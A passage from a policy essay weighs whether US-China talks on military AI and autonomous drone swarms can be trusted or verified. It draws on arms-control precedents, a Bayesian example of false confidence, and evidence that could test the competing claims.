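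The Biological Weapons Convention, which had no system of inspections, is a bad precedent. The Soviet Union signed it in 1972 and then secretly built the largest germ weapons programme in history, which Russia did not admit until 1992. The United States gave up little under the treaty, because Nixon had already ended the American programme in 1969 and the Pentagon had no strong wish to revive it. The Pentagon does want autonomous drones, so it would lose more from a similar deception.

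Critics also say that Washington makes concessions to get meetings. Reuters reported in May 2023 that, after the balloon affair, the State Department had delayed human rights sanctions and export controls on China to avoid further damage to relations. Trump's suggestion that his commerce secretary held back over Megaspeed fits this pattern. If American officials want talks badly enough to delay other policies, China can gain concessions just by agreeing to meet.

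Then there is false confidence. Some invented figures show how little a signature may reveal. Suppose American analysts think there is a 40 percent chance that China would keep a promise on human control. They also think that a Chinese government that meant to keep the promise would sign it 90 percent of the time, and one that meant to cheat would sign it 80 percent of the time, because signing is cheap and good for its image. If China signs, the chance that it will comply rises only to 43 percent:

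**(0.4 × 0.9) ÷ (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.8) = 0.43**

A president who has just announced a breakthrough is likely to feel much more confident than that, and may cut spending on defences against Chinese swarms. Analysts learn more from an action that cheats would avoid. If honest governments would exchange sealed incident records 60 percent of the time and cheats only 15 percent, China's agreement to do so would raise the estimated probability that it is honest from 40 percent to 73 percent.

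### The replies

Stokes and Remler answer two objections to talks. Some critics think that talks encourage accommodation. Stokes and Remler reply that diplomacy can also deliver firm messages, and that telling China how the United States would respond to particular acts can strengthen deterrence. Other critics think any agreement would bind the United States more than China. Stokes and Remler reply that American diplomats have an established policy to work from and can promote responsible behaviour without limiting American capabilities. They add that if China walks out or grandstands, Washington will look like the responsible party.

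The point about deterrence is convincing, and it doesn't depend on China keeping any promise. If the United States warns that it would treat an attack by a Chinese drone as a Chinese attack, whatever the software did, the warning is useful even if the PLA officer who hears it is planning to cheat. The point about established policy is weaker now than when they made it in May 2026, because the directive is overdue for an update. Their reply also supports talks better than it supports agreements, because an agreement that limits no capability can't do much to limit China's.

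RealClearWire grants that Beijing cannot be trusted but argues that the SALT nuclear talks between Washington and Moscow did not require trust, only that both sides thought no agreement was worse than an imperfect one. The argument omits that each side could count the other's missile silos by satellite, and that in 1972 they promised not to interfere with each other's satellites. Satellites cannot be used in the same way to check whether a drone needs human permission to attack.

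Hicks thinks the two countries could agree on guidelines for AI (Axios, *U.S. and China could agree on AI guidelines, says Hicks*, March 2026). Her opinion carries some weight because she started Replicator to counter China and is plainly not opposed to autonomous weapons. Guidelines are also a modest goal. Probasco and colleagues, who have studied the evidence of what the PLA wants more than most, likewise favour talks about decision aids, although they think binding commitments are unlikely. They would also keep tight controls on chip exports.

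### Doubts on the Chinese side

Chinese officials have their own reasons to doubt American promises. China was a party to the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which the United States left in 2018 although international inspectors had repeatedly found Iran within the deal's limits. The United States has since gone to war with Iran, using AI to help pick targets. A Chinese general could conclude that an American commitment lasts only while the president who made it is in office, and that complying would not protect China.

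The same general could also read Stokes and Remler, who recommend talks partly as a way to "signal strength toward China" while the United States is ahead. Scholars like Xiao already see containment in American policy, and rules that arrive just after the United States has shown what its own software can do would look to them much like the nuclear test bans. *Could military AI use be on the agenda* (Wang, 2026), a South China Morning Post article from shortly before Trump's visit to Beijing in May, noted that the war was straining relations and the two sides might struggle to agree on military AI.

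These doubts don't show that China is negotiating in good faith. The PLA's secrecy would make its promises hard to believe even if American conduct had been perfect. But the false-confidence argument applies to both countries, and Chinese analysts who assessed an American commitment in the same way would probably not find it much more reliable.

### What evidence could settle

The claim that talks restrain the side that obeys can be checked. If it were true, a promise to China should have slowed or changed some American programme, and budgets, testing rules or testimony to Congress would show it. No public evidence of this has appeared so far. The Pentagon issued its timetable for the Autonomous Warfare Command 11 days after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. This should reassure anyone worried that the pledge would constrain the United States, but it also suggests that the pledge has had no effect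 on the Pentagon.

Officials' records and the timing of sanctions could also show whether Washington makes concessions to secure meetings by delaying measures against China before each round of talks. The record is mixed, since the Commerce Department issued its new chip rule three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and a government desperate to keep China in the talks would have waited.

Researchers can use award notices, footage of exercises and the wreckage of exported drones to learn more about what the PLA buys, and perhaps to reduce uncertainty about how much Chinese officers rely on software. They would learn more from China agreeing to exchange test standards or incident records than from another statement of principle. A refusal would be harder to interpret, because a military with good records might also refuse in order to protect secrets.

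Peacetime evidence cannot show whether either military would keep a promise on human control in a war over Taiwan. If jamming cut the links to a swarm and the battle was going badly, a commander on either side would face great pressure to let the drones choose their own targets. Defence planners in both countries will have to prepare for that whether or not the two sides are talking, which is a good reason not to cut spending on defences because of a pledge. That risk does little to weaken the case for talks about peacetime accidents, since each side has some way of checking the other's claims through ships, radar and released records.
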